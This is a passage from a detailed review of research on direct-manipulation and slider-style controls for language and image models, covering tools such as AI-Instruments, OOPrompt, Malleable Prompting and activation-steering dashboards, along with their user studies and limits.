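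Newer models still make mistakes after finding the right object. In *Omni2Web*, Han, Xing and colleagues (2026) collected 918 screen recordings in which people asked for changes to a web page by talking and pointing with the cursor, using words like "this" and "there". The best of the models that edited the pages directly, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got both the target and the edit right in 42.59% of steps. In another 16.68% it found the target but failed to make the requested change, so it failed in more than a quarter of the steps where it found the target.

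That test is harder than DirectGPT's because the models had to work out from video and sound what the person was pointing at. Han and colleagues also tested a coding model without this difficulty, giving it written instructions that specified every target and action. It scored 95.79 out of 100 for finding the target and 91.69 for making the edit, but only 74.01 for leaving the rest of the page undamaged. Another model did the scoring, and the last figure reflects the number and severity of unwanted changes, so it isn't a percentage of pages.

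The damage can build up over a series of edits. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models long sequences of paired editing tasks. The second task in each pair reversed the first, so a perfect model would end with the original document. After 20 edits, three of the strongest models of early 2026 had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. The instructions were typed, and the edits were much more complex than replacing a word. One task was to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them again.

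DirectGPT inserts only the selected part, which would prevent this kind of damage in a small edit. It wouldn't help with the ledger, because that task would require selecting the whole document.

A product can also let people select part of an output without limiting edits to that part. In *Gpt-image-1 problems with mask edits*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply apparently from the company explains that an image model only roughly follows the area a person marks for editing. Edits could spill into nearby areas or regenerate most of the picture. The model is an older one, but the problem is easy to miss in any such tool, because a person who marks part of a photograph will reasonably assume that the rest won't change.

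### Later interfaces

Some of DirectGPT's features soon appeared in Canvas, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in October 2024. In *Voice-based Direct Manipulation to Foster Inclusion in Intent-driven User Interfaces*, Colazzo, Pucci and Matera describe how Canvas users can highlight a passage to limit what a request applies to, edit the text by hand, undo changes and compare versions. They are mainly concerned with blind and visually impaired people, for whom pointing at a screen may be no help. They propose letting a listener step through a text sentence by sentence and apply spoken requests to the current sentence, but they had not yet tested this with users.

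*Textoshop* (Masson, Kim and Chevalier, 2024) extends the idea with tools borrowed from drawing software. People drag the edge of a passage to shorten it, or choose a tone from something like a colour wheel. Twelve participants compared it with a text editor plus a replica of ChatGPT, this time with the newer model gpt-4o. They finished tasks in an average of 2 minutes 23 seconds with Textoshop and 3 minutes 19 seconds with the editor and chat, and rated their own success at 4.6 and 3.9 out of 5 respectively. These results resemble DirectGPT's, and again participants judged their own success. But four of the twelve preferred the ordinary editor and chat for exploring different versions of a text, where there was no fixed target.

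Textoshop also shows that giving a gesture a precise effect can take a lot of work. The model could not reliably cut a text to a given number of words, so the program requested eight versions of each resized text, with slightly different target lengths, and pieced together the combination closest to the size the person had dragged to.

The 2025 curriculum study by Faraji and colleagues is less encouraging for DirectGPT's design. The study's saved commands were more like DirectGPT than its ready-made buttons were, but only the buttons significantly improved on chat. Both ran on gpt-4o. The teachers described the saved commands as flexible but harder to learn.

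The task may explain much of the difference. Topics in an outline have titles, so they are about as easy to refer to in words as a loop in a program. The teachers were also planning courses in their own subjects, with no highlighted target to copy, so a good part of the work was deciding what to ask for. Pointing doesn't help with that, whereas a list of buttons suggests some possibilities. Faraji and colleagues didn't test these explanations, and their participants also varied much more in their experience of ChatGPT than Masson's did.

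DirectGPT was also poor at selecting whole classes of objects. Masson and colleagues conceded that typing "all red circles" is easier than clicking on each one, and suggested letting a prompt produce a selection that the person could then adjust. Valadez, Avina and Signer (2026), in *A Hybrid GUI-LLM Interface Paradigm for 3D Scene Customisation*, built something similar for three-dimensional models of cities. Users can ask for all buildings over 50 metres to turn red, and the system keeps the condition and the colour as separate settings that they can see and change by hand.

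Twelve people used three versions of that system: one with only graphical controls, one with only prompts and one with both. Those who started with the graphical controls tended to recognise more of the language model's errors later. Valadez and colleagues call this trend exploratory, and it could be due to chance because each starting group was so small. If the trend is real, setting the conditions by hand may have taught people what a correct result should look like.

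## AI-Instruments and OOPrompt: prompts turned into reusable objects

DirectGPT turned each finished prompt into a toolbar button, but participants had only three minutes per task to reuse one. Two later projects made the saved prompt the main part of the interface. *AI-Instruments* (Riche, Offenwanger and colleagues, 2025) did this for pictures, and *OOPrompt* (Xu, Ma and Chen, 2026) did it for writing and planning. Both teams wanted to save people from having to work out the wording of a prompt again.

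### Intentions, reflection and grounding

In 2000, Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay proposed three principles that Riche and colleagues at Microsoft later adapted to generative models. They first expanded what can become an object. In an ordinary drawing program, only commands that programmers have written can become tools. A language model can attempt almost any request, so people can turn their own intentions into tools. For example, "Redraw this as a watercolour" can become a brush.

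Under the old principle of polymorphism, designers had to decide what a command meant for each kind of object. A model can infer what "watercolour" means for a castle or a bird, but it may get this wrong, so Riche and colleagues recast polymorphism as a principle they call reflection. The interface should show several readings of an ambiguous request, and several results for any one reading. Suppose someone asks for a serene picture of a bird. A list of readings may show her that the model interpreted "serene" as pale colours, when she meant a wide, empty sky. Four finished pictures may show her that she would prefer a heron to a swan, which she hadn't considered. Reflection is meant for people who don't yet know what they want, unlike DirectGPT's participants, who always had a target in front of them.

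Grounding extends the principle of reuse by letting a person make an instrument from an example picture, part of a picture or another instrument, without having to describe what she likes about it. This is most useful for visual style, which people can often recognise but not name.

### Four instruments for making pictures

Riche and colleagues built four prototypes. To use prompt fragments, a person presses and holds on a picture, and a language model breaks the prompt behind it into cards, each with a type and a value, such as "style: illustration" or "content: castle". The person can drag a card away, bring one over from another picture or ask for alternative values, and each change produces a new picture.

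A generative container is a box with a prompt at the top and four pictures below. If a user drops a drawing of a bird into a container labelled "different types of bird", they get four birds in the same style.

A transformative lens is a frame with its own prompt that she lays over a picture. If she puts her heron in one corner of a forest lens, the image generator draws a forest around it. She can also stack lenses. The generator redraws the scene once she has stopped moving things for two seconds.

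The fillable brush changes only the part of a picture that she brushes over. Suppose she likes the shading in an old drawing but can't say what makes it distinctive. She samples the drawing with an empty brush, much as she would pick up a colour in a paint program. GPT-4o, the language model in the prototype, writes a description of the style into the brush, which she can edit. She then scrubs roughly over the tower in a picture of a castle, and a separate program finds the tower's exact outline. GPT-4o writes a prompt based on the brush's description, the picture and the selected part, and the image generator uses this prompt to redraw the tower.

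The brush stays on the screen, so she can use it next on a picture of a harbour. Only the wording in the brush will stay the same, because GPT-4o will write a new combined prompt and the generator will interpret it afresh.

Riche and colleagues illustrate longer-term reuse with an imaginary user, Emma. She makes a picture of a heron for a social media post, and two days later she needs one of a castle for a school presentation. She opens a palette, a tray for storing instruments, and drags a colour fragment that worked well before onto the castle. She likes the colours but notices a large white space in the background, which she fills in with a brush.

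### What participants said about the instruments

The evidence for AI-Instruments is qualitative. Twelve people from a large organisation, all weekly users of generative AI, spent an hour with the prototypes. They made pictures through chat first, then tried fragments, containers, lenses and brushes, always in that order. For each instrument, they watched a video, did two or three short tasks, such as generating a picture and changing its style, and wrote down one main advantage and one main drawback compared with chat. At the end they chose the best technique for each of five general kinds of task, such as merging content or transferring a style. Riche and colleagues sorted the resulting 156 statements by theme but did not report how long people took or how closely the pictures matched what people wanted.

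All twelve participants praised being able to limit a change to part of a picture and liked seeing several interpretations and several results. These totals are weaker evidence than they seem, because the form asked everyone to name an advantage of every instrument. The individual comments are more informative. One participant said that the fragments showed how the AI had split up the prompt and where its interpretation differed from what they had in mind. That would narrow the gulf of evaluation a little, but GPT-4o writes the cards and a different model draws the picture. A card reading "tone: enchanting" is therefore GPT-4o's account of the prompt, not a record of what the image model did with it.

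One participant complained that the instruments took many steps where chat took one, and another wrote, "It's faster to get exactly what I want with prompting". Two participants didn't expect to use instruments for writing code, which fits the DirectGPT result that pointing helped least with code.

Others were about losing work. One participant found that old edits disappeared when new ones ran. Removing a lens doesn't restore the earlier picture either, because the generator makes a new, slightly different one. Riche and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the principle of reversible actions and suggest that a stored history could solve it.

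A few participants also mentioned saving instruments for later. One liked "the idea of creating and saving a lens" and applying it to different images in future. Reuse appealed to these participants, but in an hour of short tasks they had little chance to find out whether a saved instrument would still suit them when they returned to it for another purpose.

### OOPrompt: properties, templates and nesting

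Xu and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, borrowed OOPrompt's structure from object-oriented programming, where people build software from objects that bundle related data. A new object can take its structure from an existing template. In OOPrompt, the whole prompt is an object with named properties. Each property covers one aspect of what the person wants, and they can attach examples to it or mark how much it matters.

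Someone might begin by typing "Plan a trip to Los Angeles". She can then add a property called "interests", enter "local street food" and give taco trucks as an example. The value of a property can also be another prompt object, so her "schedule" can have properties of its own and she can work on it separately. On request, a language model looks for conflicts and suggests missing properties, such as the daily pace of the trip. OOPrompt keeps earlier versions and compiles everything into one prompt that combines ordinary sentences with structured data. It includes the sentences because when one participant in an early study sent only the structured data, the model sometimes explained what the data meant instead of planning or writing anything.

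Templates pass their properties on to new prompts, which Xu and colleagues call inheritance. A prompt made from the "text generator" template, for example, starts with default properties for the person to fill in. This gives some help to people who don't know what a good request should contain, as do the buttons in Faraji and colleagues' curriculum tool.

To work out what such a tool should offer, Xu and colleagues first analysed eight papers on similar ideas, including *AI-Instruments*. They then built a simple version and gave it to 20 people aged 20 to 30, of whom 18 were students and two were recent graduates. The participants worked on a problem from their own field, developed a story step by step, and planned a trip to a place they knew little about. Fourteen strongly felt that the approach was worthwhile, and five were unsure. The remaining participant, who already knew a lot about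 writing prompts, saw no need for the approach.

Much of the participants' feedback was about the drawbacks of structure. They preferred to start with a rough sentence, and some had trouble condensing their requirements into short names and values. Five regularly deleted some of the template's default properties right after creating a prompt, because the defaults were too general or didn't fit the task. Several asked for a way to exclude things, and one said, "Users may not know what they want, but know what they don't".

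Xu and colleagues turned these comments into a design space, a list of the decisions a designer of such a tool has to make. The decisions cover five stages: starting a prompt, dividing it into properties, refining those properties, sending the prompt to a model and evaluating the outcome. They include whether people should begin with free text or a form, whether one prompt can inherit from two templates, and how to handle properties that contradict each other.

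### The follow-up with eight participants

Eight of the 20 participants came back to try a fuller version. In the first of three scenarios, a project was two weeks late, and they had to tell colleagues, a manager and an angry stakeholder. In the second, they planned a retreat in Denver for 50 people. The third was a debate between Alex, who wanted to put money into stocks, and Bill, who wanted to spend it on a trip around the world. Participants had to argue for each of them in turn and then for their own view against both. They kept working until they had something they considered ready for practical use.

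OOPrompt did best on planning the retreat, where seven participants preferred it and one saw no difference. For the reports, five found it more efficient than ordinary prompting, one preferred ordinary prompting and two saw no difference. (The paper says five of seven found it more efficient, but the three groups add up to eight.) Participants said separate properties helped them organise their thoughts, change one thing at a time and remember considerations they would otherwise have missed.

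The last of these benefits is particularly hard to credit to OOPrompt. In every scenario, participants did the tasks with ordinary prompting first and then repeated them with OOPrompt. Xu and colleagues chose this order because they expected that people who had used OOPrompt first would already know what to put in an ordinary prompt. That worry is reasonable, but their order has the same problem in reverse, because anyone planning a retreat for the second time is likely to think of something new, whichever tool they use. The results also come from interviews, so "more efficient" describes participants' impressions.

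The debate went less well. Participants found it difficult to break an argument into properties, and three kept writing long sentences in OOPrompt. Xu and colleagues think this is a problem with the approach itself, not just this version of it. A report's audience and length can change independently, but each step of an argument depends on the one before, so storing the steps separately has little benefit.

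Three participants noticed delays, because OOPrompt called several language models one after another. Four missed the continuity of chat, where they could add a remark without repeating the rest. Xu and colleagues had cut each prompt off from the earlier conversation so that old versions wouldn't contradict new ones. One participant suggested converting the earlier conversation into permanent properties, which would restore some continuity but also keep old instructions in force.

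### Using a saved control in a new situation

Neither study measured whether a saved control still matched what people wanted when they reused it in a new situation. The three reports in OOPrompt's first scenario come closest, since participants could keep one prompt and change it for each reader. But participants did all three in one session, and the instructions named the new reader. Xu and colleagues also didn't count how often participants left an unsuitable property in place.

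Suppose someone has saved the property "tone: brief and confident" from her weekly updates to colleagues, and now has to tell an angry stakeholder that the project is late. She adds the property with one click, and the model writes a message that the stakeholder reads as indifferent. The articulatory distance is still short, because she only has to click. But the semantic distance has grown, because "brief and confident" no longer describes how she wants to come across, and nothing on the screen shows her this. If she had written a new prompt, she would have had to choose words for the tone, and might have thought about this particular reader while doing so.

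A property can also go out of date when something else in the same prompt changes. One participant in the OOPrompt study asked for a story with a happy, humorous tone and a good ending, then switched to a bad ending and forgot about the tone, and the story came out strange. In chat, the old instruction would also have remained in the conversation. OOPrompt has the advantage of showing both properties together, but this participant still overlooked the conflict.

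Amin, Dutoit and colleagues (2026), in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing*, built a photo editor that saves exact settings instead of words. A model turns a request such as "make the leaves pop" into ordinary sliders with suggested values. The user can connect the same control to several pictures, and the editor applies the same values to each. This makes the control predictable, but an increase in contrast that suits a dull photograph may ruin one that already has plenty. Riche and colleagues' brush stores words, so the model can adapt the edit to each picture, but the user can't count on getting the same effect twice.

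The twelve image editors who tested Amin and colleagues' system preferred the controls the model had put together to setting up their own, but felt less in control with them. Interviews showed they had little insight into why the model had chosen particular controls and values. If people don't understand a setting when they save it, they will probably find it harder to judge a month later.

In *Promptile*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches a person's past conversations for useful pieces of prompts and offers them as movable blocks. In preliminary research, they found that many instructions made sense only in their original context. To understand "make this simple enough for a primary school student", for example, you have to know which answer "this" referred to.

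Sixteen students then used Promptile to read one humanities paper and ordinary ChatGPT, with its memory switched on, to read another. With Promptile they typed an average of 51 characters per task, compared with 92 with ChatGPT, but took slightly longer to prepare their prompts (146 seconds compared with 137). They spent part of that time checking the suggestions. Fifteen of the sixteen changed at least one suggested block, and participants deleted an average of 1.24 blocks per task. One said, "Some don't really fit". This is fairly encouraging, because it shows that people do correct old wording when they see it. But the blocks came from roughly the previous month of their own prompts, and a model had already removed the ones it judged inappropriate. The count of changed blocks also leaves out any unsuitable ones that people kept.

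If people miss an unsuitable instruction, the model probably won't correct it for them. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gave eight current models a stored preference and the same request in two situations, only one of which called for using the preference. In one example, the user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market. Recommending that coffee makes sense when the user's wristband has enough credit, but in the other situation it has only enough for coffee from a self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later, although it had picked the urn coffee when choosing from a list of prepared replies.

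Across 1,227 such pairs, the models applied the preference in both situations 71.0% to 92.0% of the time, depending on the model. These rates exclude pairs in which the model hedged by offering both options, and another model scored the responses. A stricter instruction to check whether each preference applied reduced the lowest rate from 71.0% to 54.0%. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when models wrote to third parties on a user's behalf. The models that followed preferences most faithfully were also more likely to apply them where they didn't belong.

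Both tests used preferences stored in the background rather than controls a person had chosen to apply, so I don't treat the rates as estimates for brushes or properties.

The rates for visible controls could be lower, since people can delete what doesn't fit. They could also be higher, because dragging a saved property into a prompt tells the model to use it, making the model less likely to disregard it.

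*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did measure how well people completed a new task with saved material. An AI agent first carried out a task, such as screening job candidates, and participants then had to get a related one done, such as screening the same candidates for a different role. They either edited and reran a diagram of the agent's steps or wrote a new prompt with the old one available for reference. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 13 of 23 with the prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since everyone had earlier material to work from, the comparison can't show whether reuse is better than starting from scratch.

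The 20 participants' preferences suggest when reuse is worthwhile. Several favoured the diagram for small, local changes and a prompt for broad ones, which makes sense because a small change leaves most of the saved material valid. Six preferred editing the old prompt to adapting the diagram, but only one of the six would still have chosen prompting if they had to write the prompt from scratch.

Designers can make it easier to notice when old wording no longer fits. Promptile lets people see where a block came from, which may remind them what they meant by it. OOPrompt's conflict check could plausibly flag a happy tone next to a bad ending. It would be much less likely to flag "brief and confident" in the message to the stakeholder, unless the person had also added a property saying that the stakeholder was angry.

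## Malleable Prompting: sliders and switches made from words in a prompt

A saved property such as "tone: brief and confident" is either in a prompt or not. Someone who wants her message to sound slightly more confident has to find new words, and the model may overdo it. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Malleable Prompting, which lets her set the degree with a slider. The technique also marks the words in the output that the slider made more likely, so it addresses the gulf of evaluation as well as the gulf of execution.

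### From a phrase to a widget

Zhang and colleagues' imaginary user, Alice, asks for a three-paragraph blog post comparing two phones. She isn't sure what style she wants, so she clicks a star, and the language model GPT-5.3 adds preferences to her prompt. The post should now be funny, compare price and hardware, and include a table. She can delete any of these preferences.

GPT-5.3 then looks for phrases in the prompt that describe how the post should be written, and sorts them into four types. "Funny" is a matter of degree, so it becomes a slider. "3 paragraphs" is a count, so it becomes a stepper, a control for raising or lowering a number. "Price and hardware" becomes a dropdown menu with alternatives such as battery life. The request for a table becomes an on/off switch. Alice can also select any other phrase and choose a widget for it.

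The widgets work in two ways. When Alice changes the stepper from 3 to 5 or picks from a menu, the program rewrites that phrase in the prompt. The model could still produce four paragraphs instead of five. For a slider or a switch, the program takes the phrase out of the prompt and turns it into a short instruction such as "Be funny". It then controls how strongly that instruction affects each word of the post.

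### How a slider changes the next word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Malleable Prompting obtains these probabilities twice, once for the bare task (`p_0`) and once with "Be funny" added (`p_a`). The slider sets a number called λ (lambda), and the program combines the two:

`log p_λ = log p_0 + λ (log p_a − log p_0)`

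The part in brackets is the difference the instruction makes to a token. The program multiplies this difference by λ, adds it to the starting value, and rescales the results so the probabilities add up to 1. This is equivalent to multiplying `p_0` by the ratio `p_a / p_0` raised to the power λ, then rescaling.

Suppose the post has reached "The camera" and only three tokens could come next. For the bare task, their probabilities are 0.6 for "works", 0.3 for "performs" and 0.1 for "flirts". With "Be funny" in the prompt they are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If Alice sets λ to 2, the calculation is:

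- "works": 0.6 × (0.3 / 0.6)² = 0.15
- "performs": 0.3 × (0.3 / 0.3)² = 0.30
- "flirts": 0.1 × (0.4 / 0.1)² = 1.60

These add up to 2.05, and dividing each by that total gives about 0.07, 0.15 and 0.78. Other settings give the following probabilities:

| Next token | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| performs | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
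| flirts | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

At λ = 0 the instruction has no effect, at 1 it has the effect it would have in an ordinary prompt, and above 1 the program exaggerates it. The exaggeration grows quickly. If an instruction makes a token ten times as likely, at λ = 3 the program multiplies that token's probability by 1,000 before rescaling.

The slider has seven positions, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5. An ordinary prompt corresponds to the third position, so the middle position already exaggerates the instruction. The bottom position removes the instruction but doesn't reverse it, so setting a "formal" slider to zero gives the model's usual style, not slang. Zhang and colleagues also tried negative values, but left them out because they were hard to interpret.

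With several sliders, the program calculates each instruction's difference from the bare task separately, then adds the differences together. The effect of "funny" is therefore calculated as if "formal" weren't there, although a writer asked to be both would probably choose different jokes from one asked only to be funny.

The basic method comes from *Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which used it to adjust how much a fact about the user, such as "I am a toddler", affects an explanation of Newton's second law. The method needs no training, so it works with any phrase a person types. But it takes more computing, because the model has to process each token once per slider or switch, plus two more times. The program also needs the model's full list of probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights.

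### Highlights

When Alice clicks on "funny", the program colours some of the words in the post. For each token, it divides the probability the token had when the model wrote it by the probability it would have had with the "funny" slider at zero and the other sliders unchanged. It colours the token green if the result is above 1.1 and red if it is below 0.9.

In the example with λ at 2, "flirts" would be green because its probability rose from 0.10 to 0.78, a ratio of 7.8. If the model had chosen "performs", that word would be red because its probability fell from 0.30 to 0.15. Yet adding "Be funny" to an ordinary prompt doesn't change the probability of "performs". It fell here only because the probability of "flirts" rose so much. A red word is therefore one that would have been more likely without the slider, and it may not conflict with the label.

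Highlights for menus and steppers are less direct than those for sliders. They come from a second model, GPT-5.3, which takes the prompt and the post and picks out the passages that seem to match. The slider highlights come from the same probabilities that produced the text.

Highlights help users see why a text reads as it does. One participant in Zhang and colleagues' study noticed that the prompt's request to emphasise a research article's contributions conflicted with its request for factual accuracy. The highlights helped this person decide which request to change. Three of the twelve participants wanted coarser highlights, and one of them explained that they judged tone from the whole text rather than from single words. A limit that matters for oversight is that the method can only colour words that are on the page, so it can't show that a slider has kept something out.

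### Technical tests

Zhang and colleagues tested the sliders on 100 real writing prompts, applying one, two or three style words at a time. They compared their method with telling the model the desired strength, as in "formality: 2/7". Another model, GPT-5-mini, rated how strongly each quality came across on a scale from 1 to 7. Ideally, the rating would rise by one point for each step of the control, a slope of 1. The average slope was 0.61 with their method and 0.32 with the numeric instructions. Three of the researchers also rated 126 of the outputs, and their ratings agreed moderately well with the model's.

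The new method was clearly better, but these slopes were measured over a much wider range than the slider people used. In the test, λ ran from −10 to 10 in six equal steps of about 3.3, while the slider runs only from 0 to 3, which is less than one step. Zhang and colleagues set the maximum at 3 because the effect levelled off soon after. The test supports that choice, but its steps are too large to show whether the slider's seven positions are evenly spaced.

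The slope also varied widely between words. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the slope for "tense" was 0.99 with the new method and 0.10 with numeric instructions. The new method did worse than numeric instructions on "friendly" (0.10 against 0.34), "agreeable" and "warmth", which are qualities people often want in an email. With three style words at once, the new method's average slope fell to 0.43, still better than the 0.26 for numeric instructions.

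To test the highlights, the researchers kept a finished text fixed, moved one slider, and recalculated each token's probability. The highlights correctly predicted whether a token would become more or less likely 81.4% of the time, compared with 67.2% for neutral tokens, which had no highlight. The highlights' accuracy was 60.8% when the researchers moved a different slider from the one the highlight belonged to, so the highlights carry some information specific to their own slider.

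But nearly all the benefit came from the green highlights, which were right 85.1% of the time. Red ones were right only 58.1% of the time, worse than for tokens with no highlight, so people would do better to ignore them. And in actual use, when Alice moves the slider and generates again, the model writes a new post, which may not contain the highlighted words.

### The study with twelve writers

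Twelve people who used language models every day tried Malleable Prompting and an ordinary chat window, both running on Qwen3-8B. They wrote an email about a schedule change with one tool and an explanation of what a language model is with the other. They had to adapt each text for three audiences. The email, for example, went to a colleague, then a manager, and then a client who was owed an apology. Each time, participants had a target text to match and could change their own text only by prompting or using the widgets.

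A rater checked each text against four target preferences, such as tone and format, without knowing which tool had produced it, and a second person reviewed the scores. Texts written with Malleable Prompting met an average of 3.61 of the four preferences, compared with 3.31 for chat (p = .036). Twelve people each wrote three versions with each tool, so these averages amount to roughly 130 of 144 preferences met with Malleable Prompting and 119 of 144 with chat.

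Participants felt a much larger difference than the results showed. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their sense of control at 6.25 with Malleable Prompting and 4.08 with chat, and their understanding of how prompt changes affected the output at 6.25 and 3.25. The small gain in results may be partly because chat already met most of the targets and left little room for improvement. Still, someone who went by the ratings alone would greatly overestimate how much closer the texts came to their targets. Participants rated how well they could convey their preferences, the measure most directly related to stating a goal, at 6.00 with Malleable Prompting and 4.75 with chat, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

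It is also unclear how much the sliders contributed, because the chat window had no highlights, no diagram of earlier versions and no star to suggest preferences. Participants used the star to add preferences to 22 of the 24 first prompts they sent with Malleable Prompting, including those for a piece of their own writing, and they kept 93% of the words it suggested. All twelve said they valued the suggestions. These may have helped them find things they wanted, but people can accept a suggestion with one click without already having that preference. Hutchins and colleagues' concern that people may come to want what the controls offer applies here too.

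Participants used the sliders as intended. Sliders made up about half of the widgets they created but received 86% of the adjustments. Participants mostly set menus and switches only once. One participant had asked chat for something shorter, hoping for half the original length, and got a fifth of it. Eight of the twelve participants still preferred plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks.

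### What a "professional" slider moves

One participant said that for a quality like "professional", they had to "test the maximum first to find where the boundary is". This is a sensible way to learn what a slider does, but the lesson may not apply to the next prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the sliders "contextual control handles" and saying that qualities such as "funny" and "professional" depend on context and can't be completely separated from one another.

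The "professional" slider exaggerates every difference that the words "Be professional" make to this model's writing on this task. Suppose someone turns it up before writing to the angry stakeholder. She probably expects politeness, accurate facts and no jokes. If the words also make the model a little less apologetic, the slider will exaggerate that too, and she may send a colder message than she intended.

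Style words do have such side effects. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to reply in one of 13 styles and had another model compare each reply with a neutral one of about the same length. In everyday conversation, asking for a friendly reply made the replies of six of the eight models noticeably less professional. With Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the judging model found the friendly reply more professional than the neutral one only 37.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Friendly replies contained more words like "wonderful" and more offers of help, which made them warmer but less formal.

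The side effects vary by model. When people asked for help with a task, a request for professionalism made GPT-5-mini seem more empathetic but made Llama 3.1 8B seem less friendly. Asking for both qualities usually restored the quality that had declined, but weakened the originally requested quality by an average of 13.5 percentage points. A second slider might therefore help the person writing to the stakeholder, but she would first have to notice that the text sounded cold.

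A style slider can also change what a text claims. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with four increasingly playful versions of an explanation of language models, and describe them as preserving the underlying content. The plainest version warns that a language model may give incorrect or biased information and that people should check its output. The other three leave this warning out, and the most playful one also says, falsely, that the model trained on "every conversation, book, movie, and meme ever made". This is only one example, but it shows why the limit on highlights matters. Clicking "playful" would colour the jokes green but would not show that the warning was missing.

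### Controls on a model's internal state

Other researchers have attached controls to a model's activations instead of to words in the prompt. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model writes. Researchers often build the vector by averaging the difference between activations for examples that show some quality and activations for examples that lack it.

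Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used this approach to show people what a chatbot had assumed about them. They worked with Llama 2 Chat 13B and four attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users whose attributes were known, then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that turn a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. A panel beside the chat shows these probabilities as percentages that update during the conversation. If the panel shows "female" and the user is a man, he can pin "male" at 100%, and the chatbot rewrites its answer.

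To test the pins, Chen and colleagues asked the chatbot 30 questions per attribute under opposite settings, such as high and low education. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to their settings 93% to 100% of the time. The probes that were best at reading an attribute worked less well for changing the answers, with success rates of 80% to 93%, so the team trained a second set of probes for control. The percentage on the panel and the pin next to it therefore have the same label but correspond to different patterns in the activations.

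The pins also changed things their labels didn't mention. The chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but with socioeconomic status set to low, it said there were no direct flights. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and got an eight-day itinerary after making the same change. GPT-4 could easily have matched such answers to the right setting, so the high success rates don't rule out such side effects.

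In this case, though, the side effects were informative. Nineteen people used the system to ask for advice about an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, and nearly half found biased answers by changing the settings and comparing the results. If the chatbot had classed a user as poor without telling her and said there were no direct flights, she would have had no reason to doubt it. But if she changed the setting and direct flights appeared, she would know that one of the answers was wrong. One woman got better answers after pinning her gender as male, and said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match her own profile.

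After six turns of conversation, the panel was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). But its mistakes could still explain the chatbot's behaviour. One man whose chatbot kept suggesting dresses found that the panel listed him as female. This is some of the better evidence that a control can help people find faults in a model, although Chen and colleagues didn't count how many biased answers people missed.

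Later research gives reason for caution about activation steering in general. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to steer three open-weight models on 67 kinds of behaviour. They couldn't reliably steer 15 to 20 of these, depending on the model. Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested, and the most common pattern was that answers became more elaborate or more terse. One of Chen and colleagues' participants noticed that changing the education or status setting made the answer much shorter, which could be related.

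The effects weren't always symmetrical either. Steering one of the models towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. So users can't assume that two traits that seem to go together will each strengthen the other.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that a common type of steering vector moves behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), failures are more likely when the examples used to build the vector point in inconsistent directions. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) write in *SteerCheck* that changing a model's behaviour doesn't establish that the vector acts specifically on the concept in its label.

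People can still get useful results from such a control. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) gave 14 people a slider between opposite qualities, such as "budget" and "luxury", for tasks like choosing a gift. Participants had already rated their own preferences on the same scales. The researchers measured how closely the chatbot's suggestions resembled reviews of cheap or expensive places, and made similar comparisons for the other scales.

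The correlation between the slider's position and the suggestions was 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The suggestions also matched people's own preferences better with the slider (0.46) than with prompting alone (0.11). Participants had no target to copy, so this study comes closer than Zhang and colleagues' to measuring intended goals. However, it favoured the slider, which showed people the quality being measured, while those who only typed had to think of mentioning it.

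Despite the better match, participants didn't feel significantly more in control or more satisfied with the slider than with prompting. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found a small improvement in results and a large one in participants' sense of control. Both studies were small, but together they suggest that people's sense of control is a poor guide to how well a control works.

Bo and colleagues also tested a version that set the slider automatically from people's choices between pairs of answers. For one participant, it wrongly settled on a strong preference for cheap gifts. The participant could override the slider by prompting, but had to keep typing requests for luxury.

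### Sliders that a program discovers

With all the controls so far, somebody chose a label and the system then tried to produce the matching effect. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) finds the effects first and labels them afterwards. A model writes 30 drafts in response to the same prompt, and the system records the average activations for each draft. It then uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, to pick out up to three ways in which the drafts differ. A second model reads drafts from the two ends of each direction and gives the direction a short name, which appears on a slider. Moving the slider steers the activations in that direction.

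For an urgent message about a production crash, the sliders were "Urgency", "Formality" and "Directness". For a description of a thunderstorm, they were "Vividness", "Sensory" and "Dissonance". The names are guesses at what a direction means, and some are vague. One slider for a message congratulating a team was called "Tone", which gives little idea of what moving it would do. DimSteer partly makes up for this by showing a sample of text from each end and marking what changed between drafts.

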